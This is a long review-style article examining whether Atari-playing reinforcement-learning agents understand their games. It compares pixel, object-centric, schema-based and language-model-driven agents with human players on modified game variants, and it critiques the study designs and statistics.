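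The agents were trained without sticky actions, which may have let them rely more on exact timing. Repeating the experiment with sticky actions would show how much this matters. This should be practical because playing all the modified games took about two hours on one graphics processor, although training the agents took much longer.

### The cost of leaving the original behind

Rebuilding a game requires much more work than editing its memory. JAXtari still covers fewer than the 57 games researchers typically use, and it omits the original mode and difficulty switches. Toybox's developers had no reliable specification to work from, and found that even Atari's manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that isn't in the game.

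A rebuilt game still differs slightly from the original. According to Delfosse and colleagues, differences in implementation and random number generation are enough to stop a policy from transferring directly between independently written versions of a game. This failure is a sign of how narrow the policies are, but so many details differ at once that it doesn't show what the agents rely on. Experimenters also have to train new agents in the rebuilt game, because the many published agents trained in the ALE are of little use there. HackAtari can test those published agents directly.

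A rebuilt game keeps the original developers' basic design but lacks the protection from experimenter's bias that the console's switches offer. Someone who tries 20 modifications and reports only the three that break the agent could make almost any method look fragile. Choosing the edits before running the agent and reporting all of them would limit this bias.

Even an edit with a simple name can change several things. In the JAXtari paper's Kangaroo example, the fireballs that replace the coconuts are also larger, so an agent might fail because of either the new image or the new size. Testing each change separately would be easy and would make better use of the control a rebuilt game provides.

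The best check on a surprising result is to repeat it in the original game where possible. LazyEnemy, for example, exists in both HackAtari and JAXtari. An experimenter could train the same kind of agent in each version and compare how performance changes. If the agent failed in both, small differences between the two programs would be unlikely to explain the failure.

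## Testing agents of other designs on the same changes

A pixel agent may fail in a variant because nobody could play that variant well without practice. This explanation becomes much less likely if an agent of another design trains on the same game and then passes the same test. The comparison can also suggest what the first agent lacked, provided the two agents don't differ in too many other ways.

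Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Schema Networks*. They built an agent that learns rules about objects and uses them to plan its moves, then tested it against A3C, which learns a policy directly, on rearranged versions of Breakout.

### Learning rules about objects

A Schema Network receives a list of entities, each with a set of yes-or-no attributes. In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object was an entity, and its attribute was the part it belonged to, such as one of 30 parts of the paddle. A vision system has to supply this list, and Kansky and colleagues assumed that the system makes no mistakes.

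A schema is a rule that predicts, if all of its conditions hold now, that some attribute will be present or a reward will arrive at the next step. For example, a schema could predict that a piece of the paddle will move one place left if the player presses left and no wall is in the way. Another could predict a reward when the ball is next to a brick.

The network predicts an event if at least one schema predicts it. If no schema predicts that an object will move, the network predicts that it will stay where it is.

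A schema's conditions refer to an entity and its neighbours within a fixed distance, so the same schema applies anywhere on the screen. If the network learns how the ball bounces off the paddle at the bottom, it can use that rule when the paddle is higher up.

To learn these rules, the program turns recorded play into a table of zeros and ones. Each row $x$ describes one entity and its neighbours at one moment, and the matching label $y$ records whether the attribute of interest was present at the next step. A schema is a column $w$ with a 1 for each condition it requires. It fires when no required condition is missing:

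$$(1-x)\cdot w = 0$$

Suppose $w=(1,0,1,0)$, so the schema requires the first and third conditions. It fires for $x=(1,0,1,1)$, but not for $x=(1,0,0,1)$, where the third condition is missing.

The program looks for a set of schemas $W$ that predicts well and has few conditions:

$$\min_W\; \frac{1}{D}\,\lvert y-f_W(X)\rvert_1 + C\,\lvert W\rvert_1$$

Here $X$ is the whole table, $D$ is its number of rows, and $f_W(X)$ is the prediction when any schema in $W$ fires. The first term is the share of wrong predictions. The second term counts the conditions, and $C$ sets how much simplicity matters.

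Finding the best set of schemas takes too long in all but very small games, so the program adds one schema at a time. Each new schema must explain some events that the existing ones miss, and it must never predict an event that didn't happen in the recorded data. The program then removes every condition it can without causing a mistake. This works only if the same situation never leads to two different outcomes, so Kansky and colleagues used a deterministic game and removed contradictory examples from the data.

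### Planning from the rules

The network doesn't learn a policy at all. It chooses actions by working through its rules:

1. It predicts forward over a limited number of steps to find rewards that might be reachable.
2. It picks the earliest positive reward and works backwards to find actions that would produce it.
3. If no sequence of actions works, it tries the next reward.
4. It adjusts the plan to avoid as many negative rewards as it can.
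5. It acts, then plans again.

In Breakout, the chain might run backward from a point to a brick, then to a bounce, and then to a paddle position. The joystick actions are those that get the paddle there in time.

The backward search is necessary because the forward pass can classify impossible rewards as possible. If an object could move to either of two places, and a reward requires it to be in both at once, the forward pass may make this mistake. The backward search would find no way to get the reward.

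A policy trained in one layout may be useless when the layout changes, but a planner only needs to make a new plan, because the rules of movement still hold.

### The Breakout variants

Kansky and colleagues tested the agents on five altered versions of the game:

- **Offset paddle.** The paddle is a few pixels higher than usual.
- **Middle wall.** A wall stands in the middle of the screen, so the player has to aim around it to reach the bricks.
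- **Random target.** The ball has to hit a small group of bricks, which then disappears and comes back somewhere else.
- **Juggling.** There are no bricks. Three balls are in play, launched so that a perfect player could keep them all up.
- **Half negative bricks.** Six colours of brick earn a point and two colours cost a point. The bricks that earn points fill one half of the wall and the others fill the other half.

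For the first four tests, A3C trained for 200,000 frames in the standard game. The Schema Networks trained for 100,000 frames in a smaller version called Mini Breakout, so even the standard game was new to them. For the test with negative bricks, both methods trained for 200,000 frames with the colours in random positions.

Kansky and colleagues tested A3C with the ordinary image and with 34 extra channels that marked the objects and the parts of the paddle. The table gives average scores per episode, with the reported spread in parentheses.

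| Test | A3C, image | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | – | – | 36.3 (6.2) |
| Offset paddle | 0.6 (20.1) | 11.1 (17.4) | 41.4 (6.3) |
| Middle wall | 9.6 (17.4) | 8.0 (14.6) | 35.2 (12.2) |
| Random target | 6.8 (5.0) | 6.9 (6.2) | 21.4 (5.0) |
| Juggling | −39.4 (14.6) | −17.5 (17.4) | −0.1 (0.3) |
| Half negative bricks | −3.8 (7.6) | 1.6 (6.4) | 5.8 (4.3) |

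The Schema Networks scored about as well with the paddle moved or a wall in the way as in the standard game. In the juggling test, where the best possible score is presumably zero, they hardly ever dropped a ball. Kansky and colleagues point out that the player has to respond to the lowest falling ball. The planner does this almost automatically, because when it can't find a positive reward, it starts from the earliest negative one and searches for a way to prevent it.

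They also compared Schema Networks with progressive networks, which freeze the network from an old task and connect a new one to it. This comparison used only the middle-wall variant. Both methods trained for 100,000 frames on the ordinary layout and then for 45,000 on the variant. The progressive networks needed much of that time to learn the new layout, while the Schema Networks played well from the start and learned nothing more.

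### How much the comparison shows

The results are good evidence that someone can build an agent that handles these changes, but weaker evidence that A3C failed because it had learned the wrong thing.

The main problem is that A3C's score in the standard game is missing, so nobody can calculate how much the change reduced its performance. A3C may have played the standard game well and done much worse after the change, or it may never have played well. Its training was also short, at 200,000 frames compared with 50 million in Farebrother and colleagues' experiments. The rebuilt game was simpler than the original, so A3C may have needed far fewer than 50 million frames, but Kansky and colleagues report that it learned less reliably than their method.

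Two other choices favoured A3C. Its scores in the first four tests average the best two of five training attempts, while the Schema Network scores average all five. A3C's extra object channels also included part labels only for the paddle, so it did not receive some irrelevant information that the Schema Networks had to learn to ignore.

Those channels partly answer the objection that one method received parsed objects and the other pixels. They seem to have helped A3C with the moved paddle and the three balls, but made no difference with the middle wall or the random target. So the object information alone doesn't explain the gap. A3C still had to learn, at least to some extent, what to do in each part of the screen separately, whereas the schemas applied everywhere by design. The Schema Networks also planned ahead, which A3C did not. The experiment can't show how much each of these differences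 contributed.

The test with negative bricks is the fairest in one respect, because Kansky and colleagues trained both methods until they stopped improving. It also has the smallest gap between the two methods. A3C with object channels scored 1.6 against 5.8, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either method.

The researchers built the game themselves and kept its dynamics the same in every variant, so an agent with a correct model of the standard game had nothing new to learn. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can reuse such a model, but it shows little about how the agent would handle variants that change the rules. In the original Breakthru mode, the ball passes through the bricks, so a schema that makes it bounce would be wrong, and the plans would fail until the network learned a new rule.

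I would like to see A3C trained until it plays the standard game well, and then both agents tested on the layout changes and on Breakthru. If A3C's scores still collapsed in the new layouts and the Schema Networks' scores collapsed only in Breakthru, the evidence for Kansky and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

### A later version that could not always finish

Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method. Their network predicts what will change, using one set of schemas for attributes that appear and another for those that disappear. If $s_t$ is the current state, $\Delta^+$ the predicted additions and $\Delta^-$ the predicted removals, then

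$$s_{t+1}=s_t-\Delta^-+\Delta^+$$

The agent again received the type of object at each pixel, and the game had no randomness. The agent had three lives and up to 5,000 steps to knock out 36 bricks.

In some episodes, the planner didn't clear the wall. Once it had opened a way through to the top, it found no reward within the steps it looked ahead, so it had nothing to plan towards. The PPO agents in Toybox were also slow to hit some of the last bricks, perhaps because they didn't aim, whereas the planner could aim but didn't look enough steps ahead.

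A short planning window could also make a variant look harder for a planner than it is. If the experimenter moved the bricks farther from the paddle, the planner might fail even though its rules were still correct. Testing it with a longer window would show whether the window or the rules caused the failure.

Gorodetskiy and colleagues also tested the trained network with two balls in play. Without further learning, its average score was similar to that with one ball. In the standard game, DQN needed far more steps than their method to reach the same performance, but this comparison uses only one DQN run and doesn't include the two-ball variant.

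Their paper shows that learned rules can also contain shortcuts. Some of the schemas depended on the player's action even though the event they predicted did not. The action and the event had happened together in training, and the learning procedure accepts any rule that never fires wrongly on the recorded data. Their planner tries to find plans that work despite such rules. A variant that separated the action from the event would expose these rules, just as LazyEnemy exposes agents that follow the opponent's paddle in Pong.

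### Object lists in HackAtari

Schema Networks combined object lists with rules and planning. Agents that receive object lists but learn a policy with standard PPO help show the effect of the lists alone. Blüml and colleagues tested several of these object-centric agents on the same 15 HackAtari variants they used to compare pixel agents.

Some agents saw simplified images with the background removed and the objects marked by masks. Others received a list of each object's type, position and size in the last two frames. The SCoBots used such lists, and their learned policy was converted into a decision tree, a series of readable tests such as whether the ball is above the paddle.

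The SCoBots did best, losing less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. Across the wider set of variants, their human-normalised score fell by about 20%, less than any other agent's. Colour changes had very little effect on the object-centric agents. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses.

Recolouring made so little difference because it didn't change the agent's input. The object lists came from OCAtari, a tool that can read positions directly from the console's memory, so a red boxer and a white boxer produce the same entry. This removes a weakness of the pixel agents, but it doesn't show that the agent learned to ignore colour. A system that had to find the objects in the picture could still fail when their colours changed.

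Two of the 15 variants, those for Boxing and Breakout, are recolourings of this kind. Leaving them out would better show how the SCoBots cope with changes that affect their input.

Object lists can't prevent the shortcut in Pong either, because they include the opponent's vertical position as well as the ball's. But a decision tree makes the shortcut easier to find, since a person can read which position the tree uses.

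A small loss in performance doesn't mean that an agent plays the variant well, since it may have been worse at the original game to begin with. The agents that used masks also trained for 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the pixel PPO agents, so the difference between them isn't due only to input.

### Relative instead of absolute positions

Most object lists give each object's position relative to a corner of the screen. In Asterix, where the player collects objects on several platforms, a cauldron 20 pixels to the right of the player then has different coordinates on every platform, so the agent has to learn the same response many times.

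Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measured positions from the player instead. If $p^i$ is the position of object $i$ and $p^\psi$ the position of a chosen anchor object, usually the player, the agent receives

$$\Delta p^i=p^i-p^\psi$$

They treated velocities the same way. If the player is at (40, 100) and a cauldron is at (60, 100), the agent receives the difference in position, (20, 0). It receives the same values if the player is at (90, 132) and the cauldron is at (110, 132), because moving the whole scene adds the same amount to both positions and the subtraction removes it.

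The study compared five PPO agents on 13 games. Four took objects as input, with either absolute or relative positions, and processed them with either a plain network or a transformer. The plain network reads the objects in a fixed order, while the transformer accepts them in any order and can weigh them against each other. The fifth agent took pixels as input. Each agent trained for 40 million frames with five random seeds.

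With their weights frozen, the agents then played one HackAtari variant of each of ten games. The transformer's typical loss was 4% with relative positions and 30% with absolute positions. The plain network's was 7% with relative positions and 62% with absolute positions.

This large difference comes from changing only how the input describes positions. But the pixel agent lost just 7%, so either these variants were mild for a pixel agent or these pixel agents were less fragile than the ones in earlier experiments. The results therefore don't show that relative positions solved a problem that makes pixel agents fail.

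The individual games are more informative. These are average scores in the default game and in the variant.

| Variant | Relative, transformer | Relative, plain network | Absolute, transformer | Absolute, plain network | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, positions switched | 90 → 92 | 91 → 90 | −11 → −11 | 93 → 93 | 92 → 91 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 32 → 32 |
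| Frostbite, ice still | 261 → 215 | 288 → 168 | 258 → 118 | 516 → 32 | 285 → 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,449 → 214 | 3,643 → 241 | 217 → 413 | 2,399 → 128 | 3,907 → 466 |
| Pong, opponent hidden | 13 → 14 | 18 → 18 | 18 → −20 | 18 → −19 | 17 → 17 |
| Space Invaders, one shield gone | 513 → 530 | 488 → 335 | 424 → 388 | 367 → 384 | 735 → 622 |

Frostbite provides the strongest evidence for using relative positions. The transformer kept 82% of its score when the ice stopped moving, while the pixel agent kept 16%. Jumping to a block at a given distance may well take the same action wherever the block is.

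In Ms. Pac-Man, every agent that could play the default game scored far lower in the new maze. An agent can use relative positions to locate the ghosts, but not to find its way through unfamiliar corridors. This failure barely affects the overall figure of 4%, because an interquartile mean excludes the worst quarter of the results.

The Pong row is harder to explain. When the opponent disappeared, both agents with absolute positions went from winning easily to losing almost every point, while those with relative positions were unaffected. Yet the opponent's height relative to the player is as useful for locating the ball as its absolute height, so switching to relative positions doesn't remove the shortcut. The result might depend on how each network handles a missing object. LazyEnemy would be a better test because it keeps the opponent in the list.

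Even more surprisingly, the pixel agent averaged 17 with or without a visible opponent, although the pixel agents that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues tested in 2024 failed even to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden. Perhaps only some PPO agents learn to follow the ball. The two edits may also hide the opponent differently. Watching both edited games and running both sets of agents in each would probably explain the difference. Until then, I wouldn't assume that every pixel agent learns the Pong shortcut.

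The results for Boxing also conflict. When the boxers switched positions, the average score of Blüml and colleagues' pixel PPO agents fell from 99 to 57, while the score of Derstroff and colleagues' pixel PPO agents hardly changed. Blüml and colleagues had trained their agents for five times as many frames. This fits the suspicion that longer training can make an agent more dependent on the default game, but other details of the training also differed.

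Derstroff and colleagues ran two tests that altered the input without changing the game's rules. In one, they shifted the whole picture within its empty border. The pixel agent lost 88% of its performance and the agents given absolute positions lost about half, while those given relative positions lost 5% or less. Subtracting one position from another cancels the shift, so the last result mainly confirms that the program works. In the other test, they shuffled the order of the objects in the list. The plain networks lost at least 85% of their performance with either kind of position, while the transformers lost nothing.

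So each design performs well under the changes that its input or network filters out. This is useful when an experimenter knows which changes to expect, but it also means that the choice of variants can determine which design looks best.

Relative positions also have drawbacks. A list of distances from the player leaves out where the player is on the screen, although fixed objects can serve as landmarks. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that this is why the transformer with relative positions scored only 13 in default Pong. They also chose the anchor, the object from which positions are measured, by hand. In a simple chasing game they made to test this choice, the agent caught its target about 22 times per episode with the player as the anchor and less than once with an irrelevant moving object.

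On the default games, the transformer with relative positions had a summary human-normalised score of 1.10, against 0.69 for the pixel agent, but the pixel agent had the higher average in 8 of the 13 games. The transformer was far ahead in a few games, especially Asterix, where it averaged 213,542 points to the pixel agent's 2,800.

### Visual features learned beforehand

All the object-centric agents above need someone to supply the objects. Another approach is to train the visual part of an agent separately, without the game's rewards, and then learn a policy on top of it. This is meant to produce general visual features that depend less on what earned points in the default game.

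Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) combined several pre-trained models in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*. For each game, they recorded a million frames of random play and trained networks on tasks such as picking out moving objects and tracking key points. They then froze these networks and trained a policy with PPO for 10 million steps.

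At each step, a small network gives every visual model a weight $w_i$ that depends on the current screen. If $E_i$ is the description from model $i$, the policy receives

$$R=\sum_i w_iE_i$$

where the weights add up to 1. In principle, the agent could rely less on a model that is not useful in a particular situation.

In the default games, the combined agent reached the maximum score of 21 in Pong and scored 2,530 in Ms. Pac-Man, more than a network trained from scratch. Averaging the models did worse in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. So did using Swin, a large model trained on other images. Piccoli and colleagues suggest this is because Atari screens look so unlike Swin's training data.

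These scores don't show that the features still work when the game changes, and Piccoli and colleagues list shifts in the data and poor robustness among the main challenges for this approach. The visual models also learned from the default game. If its bricks always have the same colours, nothing in pretraining teaches the models to recognise the same wall in new colours. Random play also knocks out few bricks, so a good player will reach boards that the visual models have hardly seen, even in the normal game.

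It would help to test such an agent on many recoloured versions of Breakout and check its visual models separately from its policy. If the key points still tracked the ball but the score fell, the problem would be in the policy. If the key points stopped tracking the ball, no policy built on them could be expected to play well.

### Programs written by language models

*PoE-World* (2025) returns to the idea of learning how a game works, but a language model writes the rules as short programs. Each program predicts some part of what happens next, such as how the ball moves or what happens when the player touches a ladder. The method then combines the programs' predictions:

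$$p(o'\mid h,a)\propto\prod_i p_i(o'\mid h,a)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o'$ is a possible next observation, $h$ is what has happened so far, $a$ is the action, and $\theta_i$ is the weight of program $i$. The method learns these weights from recorded play, so a program that predicts badly can end up with little influence.

Suppose one program gives the ball an 80% chance of moving up and another gives it 40%. If their weights are 1 and 0.5, the combined chance is about 77%, because the first program counts for more. Unlike the original schemas, these programs can represent uncertainty, so they can be used in games where the same situation can have different results.

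A planner uses the combined model to choose actions. The experiments covered Pong, Montezuma's Revenge and altered versions of both, and the paper reports that the agent generalised to unseen layouts. As with Schema Networks, this generalisation is easiest to understand when the variant rearranges familiar objects. A program for how one ball moves can apply to a second ball, but its predictions will be wrong if the rules of movement change.

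The language model was probably trained on descriptions of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, so the agent may have information about these games that wasn't in the recorded play. A pixel agent trained from random weights starts without that information. Testing the method on a new game with unfamiliar rules, and then on variants of that game, would make the comparison fairer.

No published test seems to have had a language model choose the joystick actions itself, first in an ordinary Atari game and then in an altered version. HackAtari would make such a test fairly easy to run. The experimenter would have to decide whether to tell the model that the game had changed, since a model that learned the standard rules in training might otherwise follow them when they no longer apply.

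The failures of single-game policies don't show that these models would fail too. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games, so some current models can evidently learn games they never trained on.

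## Comparing the agent with human players

Calling a variant a simplification means claiming that people find it no harder than the default game. To test that claim, researchers have to watch people play both versions. Results from other agents can't establish it, since an agent may cope with a change only because its input filters the change out.

Blüml and colleagues did this for 15 of their HackAtari variants, each from a different game. Their results support the claim for most of these variants. The results are weaker evidence that people transfer their skill better than agents do, because the people and agents took quite different tests.

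### How people did in 15 variants

The participants were adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The paper says that 160 people completed the study, but gives the number as 128 and 134 elsewhere. Whichever number is correct, that is only about nine to eleven people per game.

Each person played one game, in three stages:

1. They practised the default game for 10 to 15 minutes.
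2. They played the default game for another 15 minutes, and their scores counted.
3. They played the variant for 15 minutes.

Higher scores earned a bonus payment. The researchers also asked participants what they thought had changed and how well they understood the task.

The table gives the average scores, with 95% intervals in parentheses, and the scores of a random player for comparison.

| Variant | People, default game | People, variant | Random player |
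|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 115 (46–220) | 360 (52–930) | 2 → 1 |
| Asterix, Obelix | 1,358 (458–2,462) | 20,384 (4,624–39,712) | 219 → 2,063 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 269 (98–506) | 242 (72–470) | 13 → 0 |
| Bowling, pins at the top | 110 (88–129) | 192 (157–220) | 63 → 90 |
| Boxing, player's boxer red | −2.8 (−5 to 0) | −0.9 (−7 to 6) | 1.5 → 1.1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8 (3–14) | 10 (4–19) | 1 → 1 |
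| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 (12–22) | 36 (32–39) | 0 → 1 |
| Frostbite, ice still | 1,373 (167–2,834) | 7,540 (1,369–15,306) | 71 → 8 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 (200–791) | 2,431 (1,616–3,414) | 0 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 (518–1,492) | 674 (305–1,206) | 244 → 202 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | −15 (−18 to −10) | −12 (−17 to −6) | −21 → −21 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 2,407 (1,428–3,584) | 13,223 (8,391–18,407) | 1,534 → 520 |
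| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 (331–5,397) | 12,192 (6,836–17,288) | 70 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 (148–338) | 287 (175–436) | 138 → 126 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 2,436 (846–5,056) | 2,937 (1,200–5,197) | 675 → 656 |

The average rose in 13 of the 15 games. In six of them (Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest), the two intervals don't overlap. The other increases are less certain, although overlapping intervals don't rule out a real gain. The same people played both versions, so it would be better to calculate each person's change and put an interval around the average change.

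In Bank Heist, the average score fell by 10%, far less than the uncertainty. The variant also replaces two banks with police cars, so there may be less to rob. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average fell by about a third despite the extra practice. It seems likelier that people had also learned something specific to the first maze than that the new maze is harder. In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, agents trained in a different maze scored about as well in it as others did in the default one. With so few players, the drop could also be chance.

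In the version of Kangaroo without dangers, people averaged 2,431 points, so points are available to a player who knows where to go. This was unclear from the agents' scores alone, because even agents trained in that version scored nothing.

The Boxing result shows very little about whether the new colour disrupts human play, because people did slightly worse than a random player in both versions and so showed no measurable skill in either.

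### Beginners against experts

The participants were beginners at most of these games. In the default versions, they scored below the professional tester used for human-normalised scores in all 15 games, often by a wide margin (for example, 460 against 3,035 in Kangaroo). The agents had trained for about 2,000 times as long as the participants. PPO outscored the participants in 12 of the 15 default games but was clearly ahead in only two of the variants, those of Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

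The difference in skill makes these changes in score hard to compare. An agent that wins at Pong by 18 points can drop 39 points or gain three, while a person who loses by 15 can drop only six or gain 36. In LazyEnemy, PPO lost by 15 and people lost by 12, so they played about equally badly. This is still a failure for PPO, which had played well until the opponent stopped moving, but the human scores don't show how a strong human player would react.

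One remedy is to test experienced players. Another is to use a copy of the agent saved early in training, when it played the default game about as well as the participants. Farebrother and colleagues' saved copies of DQN would have been ideal for this in Freeway.

The variants were chosen partly because most agents did badly in them, which also favoured people. This would make the agents look worse even if people and agents were equally fragile on average but struggled on different variants.

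### How much people learn in fifteen minutes

In the variant, the agents' weights stayed frozen while people could learn throughout the 15 minutes. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, measured how much people can learn in such a short period. They recruited people who hadn't played the game before (71 for Frostbite, and 18 or 19 each for Venture, Amidar and Star Gunner), told them only which keys to use, and had them play for at least 15 minutes.

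People played better than random within the first minute. Within a few minutes they passed the scores that Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In three of the games, they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because Tsividis and colleagues plotted each person's best score so far, while the tester's score was an average. A best score never falls, and it tends to rise with more attempts even if the player learns nothing. Blüml and colleagues' participants had more practice, but they averaged only about a third of the tester's score in Frostbite and a quarter in Star Gunner.

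People still learn far faster than these agents, partly because they start with a working visual system, while the network has to learn to see. To allow for this, Tsividis and colleagues also compared rates of improvement at points where people and the network had the same score. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) summarises their result as a human advantage of orders of magnitude, even after this matching.

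A person's average score over 15 minutes in a variant therefore mixes what carried over from the default game with what they learned while playing the variant. Using the interquartile mean of each person's games makes this worse, because it discards the lowest quarter of their scores. The first game is the closest to a zero-shot test, but it is quite likely to be discarded if the person plays badly at first because the game has changed.

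The study's platform logged every action and reward, so first-game scores can be extracted without repeating the study. Six complete games of Freeway fit into the 15-minute test. If people crossed the stopped traffic easily in the first game, learning during the test would explain little of their success.

### The variant always came last

All the players also played the variant after 25 to 30 minutes on the default game, so some of the increase in their scores could have come from practice and would have occurred even if the third stage had used the default game again.

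The standard solution is counterbalancing, where half the players get the versions in the opposite order. Suppose the variant changes a player's score by $e$, and practice in the first scored stage adds $p$ to the second. The difference between a player's variant score and default score is then

$$\text{default first: } e+p \qquad\qquad \text{variant first: } e-p$$

The average of the two groups' score differences is $e$. For example, if the first group scores 300 points higher in the variant and the second group scores 100 higher, the variant itself adds 200 points ($e$) and practice adds 100 ($p$). The existing study measured only $e+p$.

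This assumes that practice helps players equally in both directions. It may help more in one direction, just as agents often transfer better in one direction than in the other. Even so, varying the order would be much better than keeping it fixed.

Practice is unlikely to explain the biggest increases. Freeway scores doubled, and the variant average of 36 is higher than the professional tester's 29.6 in the default game. A beginner could not reach that score after a few minutes of practice in normal traffic, so the stopped cars must have made the game easier. Practice alone could explain the smaller increases in Breakout, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

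When people score higher on an altered game, that is good evidence that the change made the game easier, but much weaker evidence that they carried over skill from the default stages. Someone who learned nothing in those stages would probably still score well with the cars stopped.

### What people know before they start

People also bring knowledge from outside the game. A participant already knows, for example, that parked cars on a road won't run anyone over. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge matters by removing the cues that let people use it.

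Researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, collects a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal. The table also includes a version with an unfamiliar way of climbing ladders.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
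|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects (enemies look like coins, the ladder like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
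| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to nearly 3 minutes. With all the visual cues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average time for that version was 20 minutes, which understates the difficulty if it covers only those who finished.

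Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar things behave alike, matter more than knowing what a key or a ladder is for. This ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because the harder versions remove several cues at once. Plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding them among decoys added another 3.4. The texture changes added 2.9 minutes each. Adding all of these to the original 1.8 minutes gives 13.5, well short of 20, so people seem to rely more on the remaining cues when some are missing.

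Tsividis and colleagues got a different result in Frostbite. Blurring the birds, fish and other animals didn't significantly change people's average score in their first game, which was 356 normally and 417 with the blur, though the ice, water and igloo stayed recognisable. Knowing what an object is helps only if it behaves in the game roughly as it does elsewhere, and Frostbite's birds push the player around, which nobody would guess from real birds. In Dubey and colleagues' game, the key and the door work as expected. Nearly everyone went to the key first in the original version, but only 42 of 120 did so when the key and door were plain blocks.

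Prior knowledge can even lower a person's score. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, 30 people walked a robot straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A player that chose actions at random earned almost four times as much.

For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent with a curiosity bonus on smaller versions of the platform game. It needed about as much training with plain blocks, decoys or textured space as in the original. It needed nearly twice as much only when similar things no longer looked alike. These figures are averages over only the training runs that succeeded.

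This agent trained from scratch in each version, so its result doesn't conflict with the colour-change failures in HackAtari. An agent without prior knowledge may learn equally well with a white boxer or a red one, yet still fail if the colour changes after training. Dubey and colleagues' players were also learning a new game rather than adapting to a change in one they knew. An informative test would be to let people master the original game and then switch them to plain blocks.

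### A matched comparison

A better study would divide both the people and the agents into four groups:

| Learns in | Tested in | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Default game | Default game | Skill without a change |
| Default game | Variant | Transfer |
| Variant | Variant | What equal practice in the variant achieves |
| Variant | Default game | Transfer in the other direction |

The third group is the human equivalent of agents trained on the variant, and the existing study has no such group. If people who learned in ordinary traffic crossed the stopped traffic as well as people who had practised there, either their skill transferred fully or the variant needs no practice. The third group's first games would help to distinguish these explanations, because a variant that needs no practice should be easy for complete beginners too.

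Every player should get the same information. In a study by Tsividis and colleagues, people averaged 356 points in their first game of Frostbite, 1,144 if they had first watched another player, and 1,848 if they had first read the manual. A warning that something in the game has changed could also help people, but a frozen agent cannot use one.

Researchers should test each agent twice, once with frozen weights, for comparison with people's first games, and once while it learns for as long as people play. Fifteen minutes of play is only 54,000 frames, or 13,500 choices for an agent that acts every fourth frame. DQN would probably learn next to nothing from that, since its score in Breakout with invisible bricks was still below its starting point after 10 million frames of fine-tuning. A large human lead only in the second test would mean that people mainly learn faster, while a lead in both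 would mean that more of their skill had carried over.

Some agents learn fast enough to compete with people on the second test. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes EMPA, which builds an explicit model of a game's objects and rules and uses it to plan. EMPA learned about as efficiently as people on 90 Atari-style games, often within minutes. But like a person, it starts with built-in assumptions about objects and how they interact, so its success doesn't show that a network starting from random weights could do the same.

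An experimenter could test how much of the human result comes from knowing about roads by redrawing Freeway with plain blocks in place of the chicken and the cars. People would learn to get one block past the others, and then the other blocks would stop. If people waited for the blocks to start moving again, as some of the agents may have done with the cars, much of the human advantage in this variant would come from having seen traffic before.

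## Judging what a failure shows

In ordinary Freeway, Blüml and colleagues' DQN agent made 27 crossings per game. When the cars stopped, it made none. It is tempting to conclude that the agent never understood the game. The reasoning behind that conclusion has four steps:

1. The agent played the default game well.
2. Its score fell in the variant.
3. A player who understood the default game would have kept most of their score.
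4. Therefore, the agent did not understand the default game.

The scores can show that the agent played well and then got worse, but it is much harder to show that a player who understood the game would have done better.

This partly depends on what "understood" means. It could mean having learned a particular rule that also works in the variant, such as going up unless a car is about to hit the chicken. It could also mean having a model of the game, which is reusable knowledge of how the objects move and affect each other. A low score in one variant can be good evidence that the agent lacked a particular rule, but it is much weaker evidence that it had no model at all.

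### The case that the agents lack understanding

Farebrother and colleagues chose the console's modes because policies that are "conceptually similar, at least from a human perspective" should work in all of them. In Freeway, that policy is to go up while avoiding cars, which should be easier when the cars don't move. They suspected that the Hero agent had memorised how to get through the early mazes, which would explain why it did badly in a later one.

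Blüml and colleagues describe such agents as choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. They accept that a lower score in a harder variant doesn't show this, because the agent may just be bad at adapting. So they test simplifications, where people's scores stay the same or rise.

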